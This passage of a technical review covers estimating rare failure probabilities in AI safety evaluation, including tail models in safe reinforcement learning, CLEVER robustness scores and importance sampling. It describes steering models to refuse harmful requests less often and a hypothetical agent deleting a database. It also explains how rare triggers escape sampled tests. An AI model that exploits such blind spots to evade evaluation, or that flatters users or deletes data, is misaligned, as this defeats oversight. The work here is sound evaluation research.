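The theorems can also fail because of how the cost is defined. The maxima of a clipped Gaussian policy have no useful limiting distribution, because the largest of enough draws almost certainly equals the clipping bound. The same is true of a capped episode cost when a noticeable share of episodes reach the cap. A GPD fitted to such costs may give some probability to impossible values above the cap, and will smooth out the spike at the cap. The evaluator can count the episodes that reach the cap and fit a model only to the rest.

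Whole-number costs can be hard to model even without a cap. For some common count distributions, including the Poisson, the maxima have no extreme-value limit distribution, because the jumps between whole numbers never become small compared with the spread of the maximum. When the values are continuous but rounded, the evaluator can treat each one as an interval. *A Bayesian block maxima over threshold approach applied to corrosion assessment* (2025) did this with rounded measurements of wall loss in heat-exchanger tubes, testing thresholds only at the edges of the rounding intervals. The shape estimate became stable at a threshold that kept 210 of the 367 observations.

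### How many samples a rare event needs

Two analyses appear to disagree about how many observations it takes to estimate a small probability p. Huang and colleagues conclude that it takes more than 1/p for heavy-tailed data, while Ahn and colleagues find that it takes far fewer, even for a power law.

For their sums of m independent terms, Huang and colleagues estimate the distribution of one term from data, without assuming any formula for it, and calculate the sum's exceedance probability from that estimate. For power-law terms, their estimate of the data required is (m/p)^β for some β greater than 1. For exponential terms, it is roughly

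m^(1 + √(−2 ln p/m)).

With 100 terms and a probability of one in a million, the power-law case needs more than 100 million observations and the exponential case about 1,100. Huang and colleagues caution that this argument is not fully rigorous, but their simulations support the contrast. They simulated sums of 100 terms with a probability of about 1 in 10 million. With 10,000 observations of light-tailed terms, the middle half of the estimates fell within about 50% of the true value. Even with 100 million observations of power-law terms with ξ = 0.2, more than three-quarters of the estimates were close to zero.

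Ahn and colleagues consider a single quantity and assume that its family is known. For a power law that starts at a known level u, the tail probability is p = (u/x)^(1/ξ), and only ξ is unknown. With n samples, the relative error of the estimated ξ is 1/√n. Since ln p is proportional to 1/ξ, this produces a relative error in p of about

ln(1/p)/√n.

Estimating a probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10% takes about 19,000 samples, compared with 100 million for direct counting. The calculation is the same for an exponential distribution, so the heavier tail doesn't require more samples.

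The results differ because the analyses make different assumptions about the tail beyond the data. If the evaluator knows that the whole distribution is a power law, each ordinary value provides information about ξ and therefore about the far tail. Without that knowledge, the estimated distribution ends at the largest observation. It omits the single huge values that produce large heavy-tailed sums, but includes the moderately high values that produce large light-tailed ones. Both results can be right, but an evaluator who quotes the smaller sample size must be able to justify assuming a power law.

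Fitting a GPD is a compromise, since it assumes a formula only above the threshold. Ahn and colleagues found that even when the data came from an exact GPD with ξ = 0.5, their estimator needed more samples than direct counting for probabilities down to about one in a million. They suggest that counting may be the most reliable option for probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, where people often use extreme-value methods.

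Much of this poor performance probably comes from their use of the Hill estimator, which is sensitive to adding a constant to every value. Their GPD starts at 0 and becomes an exact power law only if 2 is added to every value. By the standard large-sample formula, a maximum-likelihood fit to the same distribution would need about 430,000 samples to estimate a one-in-a-million probability to within 10% of its true value 95% of the time. Ahn and colleagues say counting would need 480 million.

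In their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, they drew samples from a distribution whose density is proportional to (ln(1 + x)/(1 + x))³, a power law with a slowly changing logarithmic factor. For a probability of about one in a million, the estimate was still not within 10% of the truth after more than a billion samples, at any of the thresholds they tried. Counting would have had a relative error of about 3% with that many samples. Maximum likelihood would probably have done better than the Hill estimator, but it would also have been biased, because no GPD matches this tail exactly at any threshold. An evaluator usually can't rule out such a factor in real costs, so it is sensible to count wherever there are enough samples and extrapolate only beyond that point.

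### CLEVER and the steep places that sampling missed

A 2018 dispute over image classifiers shows how an extreme-value estimate can fail when the sample misses the dangerous region. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Testing with known attacks shows only that a change of some size is enough to fool the classifier. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed a score called CLEVER, which estimates a distance within which no change can fool the classifier.

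The idea uses the gap between the classifier's score for its chosen class and its score for another class. If the gap is 2, and moving the input by one unit can change the gap by at most 4, then no change smaller than 0.5 can make the other class win. The difficulty is to find the maximum rate of change, which is the largest size of the gap's gradient anywhere near the input. (This is the local version of the Lipschitz constant.)

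Weng and colleagues estimated the largest gradient near each image by sampling. They drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the image, calculated the gradient at every point and kept the largest value in each batch. Because the gradient has a finite maximum, they fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 batch maxima and used the distribution's upper limit as the estimate.

The fit passed a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for nearly all images. However, such a test checks the fit only over the range where the maxima fell, and the estimate is the end of the fitted curve, which lies beyond that range. On one large network, Inception-v3, a known attack succeeded with a change smaller than the CLEVER score for up to 25% of images, depending on the target class. For those images the score was not a valid lower bound, although Weng and colleagues point out that it was only slightly too high.

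Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case in which the CLEVER score could be much too high. A fragile classifier receives inputs rounded to 255 levels per unit and behaves almost as it did without rounding. But the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient at a random point is almost surely zero. CLEVER therefore scores the classifier as if it were constant and extremely robust.

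CLEVER is intended only for functions without jumps, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very narrow, very steep ramps. If a random point has a 1 in 100 million chance of landing on a ramp, all 512,000 sampled points will miss the ramps 99.5% of the time. Narrowing the ramps increases the true maximum gradient and makes the sample less likely to include it. Nothing in the sampled values would reveal the problem, and Goodfellow concludes that an estimate of a bound cannot be treated as an actual bound.

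Later that year, Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the method is for designers who can see inside the network. A designer who knows about the rounding step can calculate gradients as if it were absent. When the researchers did this for two such input transformations, the scores no longer rose. For the easiest target class, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with coarser colours and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

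The reply deals with the staircase but not with the general objection. Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows about the problem may be able to correct for it. Without that knowledge, a user cannot tell a robust network from a failed estimate. Someone evaluating a policy with a rare, unknown trigger is in the same position, because a sample that never includes the trigger gives them no reason to look for it.

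*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared CLEVER with a method that guarantees its bounds, and found that CLEVER's estimates of the maximum gradient were only about 1% too low on average. But at one point in the training of one network, CLEVER gave about 127, while its estimates at all other points were below 4. The guaranteed method showed that 127 was too high, which made the network look more fragile than it was. Such guarantees require a lot of computation, and *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proved that for a common type of network even a good approximation is computationally hard to obtain in the worst case.

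## Estimating the tail of episode cost in safe reinforcement learning

Safe reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn reward while limiting its cost. The policy changes throughout training, so the algorithm has to keep re-estimating the cost, usually from few episodes. Most algorithms limit only the mean cost, which avoids estimating the tail. They look for the policy with the highest average return (total reward per episode) among those whose average cost per episode is at most a budget d.

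The usual way to enforce the budget is a Lagrangian penalty. Training maximises

average return − λ × (average cost − d),

and raises the multiplier λ when the average cost is above d and lowers it when the average is below. The penalty depends only on the average, not on how the cost is spread across episodes.

A policy can meet a mean cost budget of 25 and still have very bad episodes. Costs can't be negative, so the average over the worst 10% of episodes can be up to ten times the mean, or 250. A policy reaches this limit if, for example, 2.5% of its episodes cost 1,000 and the rest cost nothing. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) gives the general limit for the worst fraction ε of episodes, which is the mean divided by ε.

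### The worst episodes of trained policies

Tetteh and Fleming measured how bad the worst episodes are for five standard algorithms that limit mean episode cost. They used three navigation tasks from the common Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, in which a simulated robot has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes using its mean action, with a cost budget of 25. The table shows six of their nine results.

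| Algorithm | Task | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10% | CVaR as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |

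The CVaR was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget in all nine results, but eight of them also had a mean cost above the budget of 25. Most of these results are therefore evidence that the algorithms missed the limit they were trained to meet. Only CPO met the budget on average but exceeded it in the tail. About 73% of its total cost came from the worst tenth of its episodes, and its return was roughly a ninth of that of the best policies.

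Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR for the worst 10% of episodes is within the budget. This is much stricter than a limit on the mean, but it still allows a policy to have one episode in 400 that costs 1,000. The estimate is also noisy, because a test of 100 episodes uses only the ten most expensive. In their earlier example, where 10% of episodes cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, such a test would include fewer than ten costly episodes 45% of the time. Over many such tests, the estimated CVaR would average 88, while the true value is 100.

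### Where stricter constraints worked

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four ways of tightening the constraint on PointGoal1 and PointButton1:

- pursuing reward only in states from which a network predicts that the robot can stay safe
- telling the policy how much of its budget is left and penalising it once the budget runs out
- setting λ from the worst recent episodes instead of the average
- predicting a range of possible future costs for each action and penalising the highest ones.

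None of the 16 constrained PointGoal1 policies measured was tail-safe. As the penalties increased, the return fell towards zero, but the CVaR stayed above about 130. On PointButton1, the two methods tested had a CVaR between 200 and 420 and almost no return.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that the tail can't be controlled, because each configuration had only one training run and some of the methods were crude. For example, one version set λ from the worst 10% of the last ten episodes, which is only one episode. In the two-point example, that episode's cost would be 0 about 35% of the time and 100 otherwise, so λ would keep rising and falling even if the policy never changed.

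Results were much better in the locomotion tasks, which involve running under a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming used OQ-SAC, an algorithm that penalises the worst predicted costs and explores actions whose value is uncertain. It was tail-safe in every training run on three of the four tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth.

But the tail penalty did not make the policies tail-safe. With a penalty on the mean instead, they were still tail-safe in every run on both tasks tested. An ordinary SAC-Lagrangian policy was also tail-safe on those tasks when its training budget was 10 or 5 instead of 25, although each setting had only one run. For tasks like these, a lower mean budget may be enough, without modeling the tail.

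Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. For example, a running robot can stay just below the speed limit every time. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, one OQ-SAC policy stayed within budget in all 200 test episodes and had a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1, only 7% of OQ-SAC's episodes were both safe and high in return. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that their data can't separate this explanation from other differences between running and navigating.

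A high share of safe episodes does not guarantee a low CVaR either. In a version of PointGoal1 with two hazards, 94 of 100 episodes were within budget, but the CVaR was 116. The other six must therefore have had an average cost between 177 and 194.

### A Gaussian model of future cost

Many algorithms use a critic, a network that predicts the future cost of taking a given action in a given state. An ordinary critic predicts only the mean. WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, treats the future cost as Gaussian, and penalises the CVaR of that Gaussian.

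For a Gaussian, the CVaR has a simple formula. Let z be the level that a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability α, and let φ be its density. The integral of xφ(x) from z upward is φ(z), so the average of the values above z is φ(z)/α, and

CVaR = μ + σ φ(z)/α.

For the worst 10%, z is 1.28 and φ(z)/α is 1.755.

This formula is the main reason for choosing a Gaussian. Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) use the same approach for rewards in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*. They explain that training needs the CVaR at every update, for every sampled state and action, and at several risk levels. Estimating it by sampling each time would take far too much computation.

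The two-point example shows how wrong the formula can be. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30.

| Worst fraction of episodes | True CVaR | Gaussian CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 34 |
| 10% | 100 | 63 |
| 1% | 100 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 111 |

The Gaussian overstates the CVaR for fractions above about 19%, understates it between 19% and 0.35%, and overstates it again below 0.35% because it assigns probability to costs above 100, which never occur. With a budget of 25 on the worst half, using the Gaussian would mean rejecting a policy that meets the budget. With a budget of 70 on the worst tenth, it would mean accepting a policy whose CVaR exceeds the budget by 30.

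These errors are modest compared with the errors in tail probabilities described earlier, which can reach factors of thousands or millions. For any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the CVaR for the worst fraction α is at most

μ + σ √((1 − α)/α).

This holds because the covariance between the cost and an indicator for the worst cases can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. At 10% the square root is 3, and the two-point example reaches the limit. The Gaussian formula can therefore understate the distance between the mean and the CVaR by a factor of at most 1.7 at 10%, 3.7 at 1% and 9.4 at 0.1%. These limits hold only if the critic's mean and standard deviation are right, which is hard to achieve when costly episodes are rare.

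### Whether a bounded loss makes the Gaussian acceptable

Tang and colleagues argue that the Gaussian's light tail is not a serious restriction because their losses are bounded. They trained a simulated car to turn left across oncoming traffic and to merge onto a highway. The worst possible outcome was a collision, which had a reward of −50. An unfinished manoeuvre had a reward of 0, and a completed one had a positive reward that was larger if the car was faster.

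The bound rules out a power law, but it doesn't make the Gaussian accurate. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing a collision, with a reward of −50, and otherwise earns 40. Its mean reward is 39.1 and its standard deviation is 9.0. The worst 1% of cases are all collisions, so their average reward is −50, but the Gaussian formula gives +15. For the worst 10%, the true average is 31 and the formula gives 23, which is too pessimistic. The Gaussian fails here because the outcomes form two separate groups, which can happen whether or not losses are bounded.

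A better defence of the Gaussian critic is that training mostly needs to rank actions correctly. If the collision probability falls from 5% to 1%, the true average for the worst 1% of cases stays at −50 and gives the policy no reason to prefer the safer action. The Gaussian estimate improves from −17 to +15. A Gaussian critic can therefore push a policy towards safer actions even when its estimates are badly wrong. It is less useful for checking whether a policy meets a budget, because that requires an accurate estimate.

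The driving experiments don't settle the matter. At the most cautious setting Tang and colleagues report, the car had no collisions in 100 left turns under each of seven traffic conditions, while standard algorithms had collision rates of up to 49%. When merging, it collided in at most 1% of trials. But in traffic that differed from the training traffic, it completed only 1% to 7% of its merges, so it avoided collisions mainly by not merging. They also didn't test a cautious policy with a different model of the tail.

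Their printed formula also contains an error, evaluating the Gaussian density at α instead of at the corresponding level z. For the worst 1%, this gives a factor of 0.79, which is correct for about the worst half of outcomes, instead of 2.67. If their code has the same error, the most cautious policies guarded against about the worst half of outcomes, and the experiments provide little evidence about rare ones.

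### Learning the quantiles instead

Yang and colleagues extended WCSAC in 2023 with a critic that learns quantiles and so needs no Gaussian assumption. The critic predicts several quantiles of future cost, and training penalises errors asymmetrically. For the 90% quantile, predicting too low is penalised nine times as heavily as predicting too high by the same amount, so the best prediction is the level that the cost exceeds 10% of the time. The average of the highest quantiles estimates the CVaR. In the two-point example, a well-trained critic with enough quantiles would estimate almost exactly the correct value of 100 for the worst 10%.

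A critic with a fixed set of quantiles can miss rare events. The critic in OQ-SAC predicts 16 quantiles, the highest of which is the 96.9% quantile. Suppose an action has a cost of 1,000 with probability 1% and zero otherwise. All 16 predicted quantiles should then be close to zero. The estimated CVaR for the worst 25% is the average of the top four, so it should also be close to zero, but the true CVaR is 40. A Gaussian critic with the correct mean and standard deviation would give about 136, which is far too high but would show that the action is risky.

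Keswani and colleagues avoid a fixed highest quantile by giving the network the quantile level as an input and drawing levels at random during training. Their algorithm, SL-SAC, also adjusts λ using the actual costs of recent episodes, so errors in the critic don't directly affect it. They prove that the error in the CVaR for the worst fraction ε is at most

δ/√ε,

where δ is the root-mean-square error of the quantiles. If δ is 2, the CVaR for the worst 10% is off by at most 6.3, but the one for the worst 0.1% could be off by 63. An accurate fit on average therefore guarantees little about rare events.

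Keswani and colleagues report that SL-SAC had the lowest mean cost in 7 of 10 tasks. Its mean cost on Ant, a four-legged runner, was 3.6, compared with 10.6 for WCSAC, and both averaged zero on HalfCheetah. Mean costs are weak evidence about the worst episodes. SL-SAC also learns rewards differently, and that difference, rather than replacing the Gaussian, may explain its advantage on Ant.

Gaussian and quantile critics both usually discount future costs, often by 1% per step, so a cost of 1 on each of 1,000 steps counts as only about 100 at the start of the episode. A critic's CVaR estimate can therefore be within the budget even when the CVaR of the undiscounted episode cost exceeds it.

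Critics also predict cost from a particular state, which can hide differences between episodes. Suppose 10% of layouts always cost 100 and the rest always cost nothing. A perfect critic given the layout would predict each episode's cost with certainty, so the CVaR would equal the mean in every state. Averaged over layouts, the penalty would be based on a cost of 10, as if training had ignored the tail. This may partly explain why tail-aware critics failed in navigation, where every episode has a new layout.

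### EVAC, an early extreme-value critic

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced EVAC. Its critic uses ordinary quantiles up to the 96% level and a GPD above it, with a separate shape and scale for each state and action. Training minimises the CVaR of the predicted loss.

The GPD can smooth the tail, but it adds little information. EVAC fits it to values drawn from the critic's upper quantiles rather than to observed losses, so if those quantiles don't reflect a rare disaster, the fitted tail won't either.

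In the main experiments on running robots, each step above a set speed or angle had a 5% chance of triggering a penalty. On HalfCheetah, EVAC spent 2.9% of its steps above the threshold, while three quantile-based algorithms spent 17% to 41%. EVAC also spent the smallest share of steps above the threshold on the other two robots, though with the lowest return of the four algorithms.

However, these penalties were not very rare. A robot that spends 100 steps above the threshold has a 99.4% chance of at least one penalty. Its number of penalties follows a binomial distribution, which is light-tailed and fairly close to Gaussian. A Gaussian critic might therefore have done well in these experiments, but Somavaji NS and colleagues did not include one. When they drew the penalties from one side of a Gaussian instead, EVAC still crossed the HalfCheetah threshold least often, but its average return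 in the worst 5% of cases was the lowest of the four algorithms.

### EVO, step by step

Gao and colleagues applied extreme-value theory to cost budgets with an algorithm called EVO. It fits the GPD to costs accumulated over whole episodes, so differences between layouts do affect the estimated tail. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and use its mean episode cost as the threshold.
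2. Fit a GPD by maximum likelihood to the amounts by which costs exceed the threshold, including costs from earlier policies.
3. Calculate a higher level, called the risk boundary, from the fitted GPD.
4. Replay past experience, giving priority to samples with unusually high rewards or costs.
5. Update the policy to raise its return while keeping the risk boundary within the budget.

If k of n costs exceed the mean, the risk boundary is

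mean + (σ/ξ) [(1 − νn/k)^(−ξ) − 1],

where σ and ξ are the GPD's scale and shape, and ν sets how far into the tail the boundary lies. For example, suppose the mean cost is 10, 40 of 100 episodes cost more, σ is 10, ξ is 0.2 and ν is 0.3. The boundary is then the level that 10% of episodes should exceed, which comes to 26. With a budget of 25, the policy has to become slightly safer, although its mean cost is well within the budget.

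The priority of a sample is the sum of its quantile levels under two GPDs, one for rewards and one for costs. A sample at the 99% level on both has a priority of 1.98, so the algorithm replays it about twice as often as a sample at the 50% level on both.

Gao and colleagues tested EVO on four navigation and four locomotion tasks, with six training runs each and a cost budget of 25. They report that its average cost quickly fell within the budget and stayed there, with returns similar to CPO's. They describe this as zero constraint violations, but their learning curves show average costs, and many episodes can still exceed 25 when the average is below it.

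They also scored each algorithm by dividing its average return by the share of episodes that violated the constraint, plus a small constant. EVO scored best on seven of the eight tasks, though it led by only 0.233 to 0.231 on HalfCheetah. The share of violating episodes is much closer to what an evaluator needs, but it can't be recovered from the combined score.

### Problems with EVO's tail model

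The mean is a very low threshold for a GPD, and even a moderate reduction in the threshold could lead to more violations. When Somavaji NS and colleagues lowered EVAC's threshold from the 96% to the 90% quantile on HalfCheetah, the share of steps above the speed limit rose from 2.9% to 35%, though results varied widely between training runs.

In the two-point example, the threshold would be 10 and every exceedance would be 90. The best-fitting exponential tail (a GPD with ξ = 0) gives the correct CVaR of 100 for the worst 10%. For the worst 1%, however, it gives 307, while the true value is still 100 and the Gaussian estimate is 90. Replacing a Gaussian with an extreme-value model can therefore make the estimate much worse when costs have an upper limit.

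Gao and colleagues fitted the GPD to only 20 samples in their experiments. Even if all 20 are exceedances, an estimate of 0.2 for ξ has a standard error of about 0.27. In the example with a risk boundary of 26, lowering or raising ξ by two standard errors while keeping the scale fixed moves the boundary to 21 or 34, and the level that 1% of episodes should exceed to 31 or 204. Twenty samples may therefore be enough for a rough safety margin near the threshold, but not for estimating rare costs.

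To get more data, EVO reuses costs from earlier policies, and it does so in a way that distorts the tail. It multiplies each old cost by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose 20% of episodes cost 100 under the old policy and 10% do under the new one, with all others costing nothing. The ratio for the costly episodes is 0.5, so EVO would record a cost of 50 in 20% of episodes. The mean is correctly 10, but the CVaR for the worst 10% is 50 instead of 100. The correct method keeps each cost at 100 and counts each costly episode as half an episode. (The printed ratio also covers a single action, while the cost of an episode depends on all of them.)

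Gao and colleagues give a proof that their estimate has a lower variance than ordinary quantile regression, following a similar argument by Somavaji NS and colleagues. They treat the threshold as known, assume as many exceedances as there are observations in the whole sample, and use the variance of an ordinary sample quantile instead of that of a fitted GPD. Without the first two assumptions, the estimators being compared are the same, because adding the threshold to a quantile of the exceedances gives a higher quantile of the full sample. A GPD fit may well be less noisy in practice, but this proof doesn't show it.

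EVO's constraint may also depend less on the tail than its name suggests. In the printed update, the GPD term doesn't change with the new policy, so each update constrains the mean cost with a lower budget. EVO also adjusts ν during training, raising it when the mean cost is above the budget and lowering it when below. If the mean stays below the budget for long enough, ν reaches zero and only the ordinary mean constraint remains.

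### The evidence against the Gaussian

Gao and colleagues used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to compare the fit of the GPD and a Gaussian to training data from eight tasks, and report that the GPD generally fitted better. This is reasonable evidence that the costs weren't Gaussian. But the statistic is insensitive to differences in the tail, and a Gaussian can do worse on skewed costs just because it fits the centre of the distribution poorly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the GPD can also fit poorly when extreme costs are close to ordinary ones.

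Better evidence would be a Gaussian critic producing unsafe policies where another model produces safe ones. Tetteh and Fleming compared their own implementation of WCSAC with OQ-SAC on the four locomotion tasks:

| Task | WCSAC return | WCSAC CVaR | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,756 | 0 | 2,868 | 0 |
| Ant | −683 | 4.5 | 2,656 | 0.9 |
| Walker2d | 481 | 34 | 1,617 | 11 |
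| Hopper | 1,016 | 180 | 877 | 1.0 |

WCSAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Ant, so a Gaussian critic doesn't always lead to an unsafe policy. The HalfCheetah result is more convincing because the policy also earned a high return. On Ant, WCSAC had a negative return, so it failed at the task.

WCSAC's failures on Walker2d and Hopper aren't clear evidence against the Gaussian either. Tetteh and Fleming fixed the multiplier λ at 5 for WCSAC and at 20 to 30 for OQ-SAC. WCSAC's weaker penalty on cost could explain its higher CVaR, whatever model the critic used.

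Other studies report different results for WCSAC on the same tasks. Keswani and colleagues found that it earned a return of 2,846 on Ant with a mean cost within the budget, which suggests that the negative return came from the implementation or its settings. On HalfCheetah, they found zero cost, while Gao and colleagues found significant violations. Disagreements this large between implementations make it hard to attribute any one result to the shape of the assumed tail.

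A fair test would keep the algorithm and its settings fixed and change only the cost model from a Gaussian to a GPD. Gao and colleagues did test EVO without its extreme-value constraint, but they replaced the constraint with a constant margin, not a Gaussian one. The constant margin also kept costs within the budget, but the return was lower.

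## Making the rare action common and reweighting

Gaussians, quantile critics and GPDs all estimate rare costs from a sample that may contain none of them. Importance sampling instead draws from a different distribution, called the proposal, under which the unsafe action is common, and then reweights the results to estimate the action's probability under the policy. Uesato and colleagues did this with the starting conditions of their simulated car and humanoid. The same reweighting works when the randomness comes from the policy's own actions.

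### The identity and the ideal proposal

Let p(y) be the probability of rollout y under the policy and q(y) its probability under the proposal. The probability of an unsafe rollout is the sum of p(y) over all unsafe rollouts. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

P(unsafe) = Σ p(y) = Σ q(y) × p(y)/q(y), summing over unsafe y.

The right-hand side is an average over draws from the proposal, in which each unsafe rollout counts as its importance weight, w(y) = p(y)/q(y), and each safe one as zero. To estimate it, the evaluator draws N rollouts from the proposal, adds up the weights of the unsafe ones and divides by N. If the proposal makes an unsafe rollout 1,000 times as likely as the policy does, each appearance of that rollout counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal gives some probability to every unsafe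 rollout the policy can produce.

The variance of the estimate depends heavily on the proposal. The ideal proposal would draw only unsafe rollouts, each with probability p(y)/P(unsafe). Every weight would then equal P(unsafe), so a single draw would give the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing P(unsafe), but a practical proposal should still aim to raise the probability of every unsafe rollout by the same factor.

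Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance accordingly. Let r be the share of the proposal's rollouts that are unsafe, and let D be the variance of their weights divided by the square of their mean weight. Then

relative error = √((1 − r + D)/(rN)).

In direct sampling, the proposal is the policy itself, so D is 0, r is the failure probability, and the formula reduces to the earlier one for counting failures. A good proposal has a large r and a small D.

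### Exceeding six standard deviations

Suppose a torque is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator wants the probability that it exceeds 6, which is about 1 in a billion. The evaluator draws from a Gaussian with mean 6 and the same standard deviation. The weight is the ratio of the two densities:

w(x) = e^(−x²/2)/e^(−(x − 6)²/2) = e^(18 − 6x).

Half of the draws exceed 6. Their weights fall from 1.5 in 100 million at x = 6 to about 4 in 100 billion at x = 7, and D is 2.9. The relative error is then 2.6/√N, so about 690 draws reduce it to 10%, compared with 100 billion for direct counting.

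A proposal that better matches the shape of the tail needs even fewer draws. Just above 6, the Gaussian tail falls almost like an exponential with mean 1/6. If the evaluator draws the excess over 6 from that exponential, every draw is an exceedance and the weights are nearly equal, so an estimate from a single draw has a relative error of about 5%.

### A proposal with too light a tail

Now suppose the torque follows a Student-t with three degrees of freedom, scaled to standard deviation 1, and the evaluator still draws from the Gaussian centred on 6. The proposal's density q falls much faster than the policy's density p, so the weight p/q grows without limit as x rises. The variance is infinite because the integral of p²/q over the tail diverges.

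The estimate is still right on average, but most individual estimates are too low. The largest of 1,000 draws is typically about 9.2, and 28% of the Student-t's probability above 6 lies beyond that, so a typical estimate misses about a quarter of the probability. About one test in 300 includes a draw above 10.5, which alone adds more than three times the true probability to the estimate. The evaluator can avoid both errors by using a proposal whose tail is at least as heavy as the policy's, such as a Student-t centred on 6.

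### A proposal that misses a way to fail

Suppose an agent can delete a database in two ways. It types the command itself with probability 1 in a billion per rollout, and it runs a faulty clean-up script with probability 1 in 10 million. The evaluator's proposal makes the typed command appear in half of all rollouts, with weights as even as in the first Gaussian example, but leaves the script's probability unchanged.

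A test of 1,000 rollouts then has a 99.99% chance of missing the script. When it does, the estimate is about 1 in a billion with an apparent relative error of 8%, but the true probability is about 100 times higher. In the remaining 0.01% of tests, the script appears with a weight of about 1, and the estimate is 1 in 1,000, or about 10,000 times too high. The estimates average out to the true probability over many tests, but this doesn't help someone who runs only one.

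The estimate provides a lower bound because it is never negative and is right on average. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 20 times the true probability in at most 5% of tests. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true probability is at least a twentieth of the estimate, but there is no similar rule for an upper bound.

### Checking the weights

The most common check is the effective sample size,

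(Σw)²/Σw².

The effective sample size equals the number of weights if they are all the same, and is close to 1 if a single weight dominates. For a rare event, the sums used to calculate it should include only the unsafe draws. In the first Gaussian example, 1,000 draws include about 500 exceedances, and their effective sample size is about 127. Including all 1,000 weights would reduce it to about 2, because the largest weights belong to low torques that don't contribute to the estimate, and an evaluator who used that figure would reject a good proposal.

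The Pareto-k diagnostic of Vehtari and colleagues applies extreme-value theory to the weights by fitting a GPD to the largest of them (the top 95 for a sample of 1,000) and reporting the shape parameter, here called k. A GPD has finite variance only if k is below 0.5, and a finite mean only if k is below 1. Vehtari and colleagues treat values up to about 0.7 as usable in practice. In the Student-t example the true k is 1, so the diagnostic would detect the problem in a large enough sample.

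Neither diagnostic can detect the missing script, because both use only the weights in the sample, and in nearly every test those all come from typed commands and look harmless. Yang and colleagues likewise note that the effective sample size can stay high however badly the proposal undersamples failures it has not produced. Building several proposals in different ways gives the evaluator a better chance of finding such failures. The evaluator can also limit the weights by drawing some rollouts from the policy itself. If a tenth come from the policy, and the weights take this into account, no weight can exceed 10. This limits the damage from a missed failure, but 1,000 rollouts would still almost certainly not include the script.

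The weights vary more as outputs get longer. An output's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small mismatches accumulate. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with standard deviation 0.2. Over 100 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has standard deviation 2, and the weight is roughly lognormal, which is heavy-tailed. The effective sample size is then about e^(−4), or 1.8%, of the number of draws. Over 1,000 tokens, a length an agent's rollout can easily exceed, it would be about e^(−40) of the number of draws, and no practical sample would be large enough.

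### Steered proposals

Angell and colleagues made their proposals by steering the model, which means changing its internal activations as it runs, so that it refuses harmful requests less often. Stronger steering produces more harmful replies, but it also moves the proposal further from the original model and makes the weights less even. They therefore tuned three settings: the strength of the steering, how much of the original model to mix in at each token, and the number of tokens after which the original model takes over completely. After that point the proposal is identical to the original model, so later tokens don't affect the weight. They chose one combination of settings for each model by searching on a tenth of the requests.

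Angell and colleagues also sampled 10,000 ordinary replies to each of 313 harmful requests. The share of these replies that were harmful generally agreed with their estimates from 1,000 steered replies, and 500 steered replies were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They therefore claim that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

They also estimated how often two models flattered the user or invented facts in response to harmless but leading questions, using 20 questions for each behaviour. Flattery was rarer, and steering had a larger advantage for it.

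The comparison is weakest for the rarest harmful replies. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful reply, 10,000 ordinary replies contain one on average, so the reference value has a relative error of about 100%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which none of the 10,000 replies was harmful. Among requests with that 1 in 10,000 chance, this would exclude 37% and make the average reference value for the rest 58% too high.

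Some of their reported estimates are far too small to check with this comparison. For one request, the estimate is 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 and 0.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. The softmax gives every reply a nonzero probability, so the zero presumably means the steered Qwen model gave no harmful reply in the sample.

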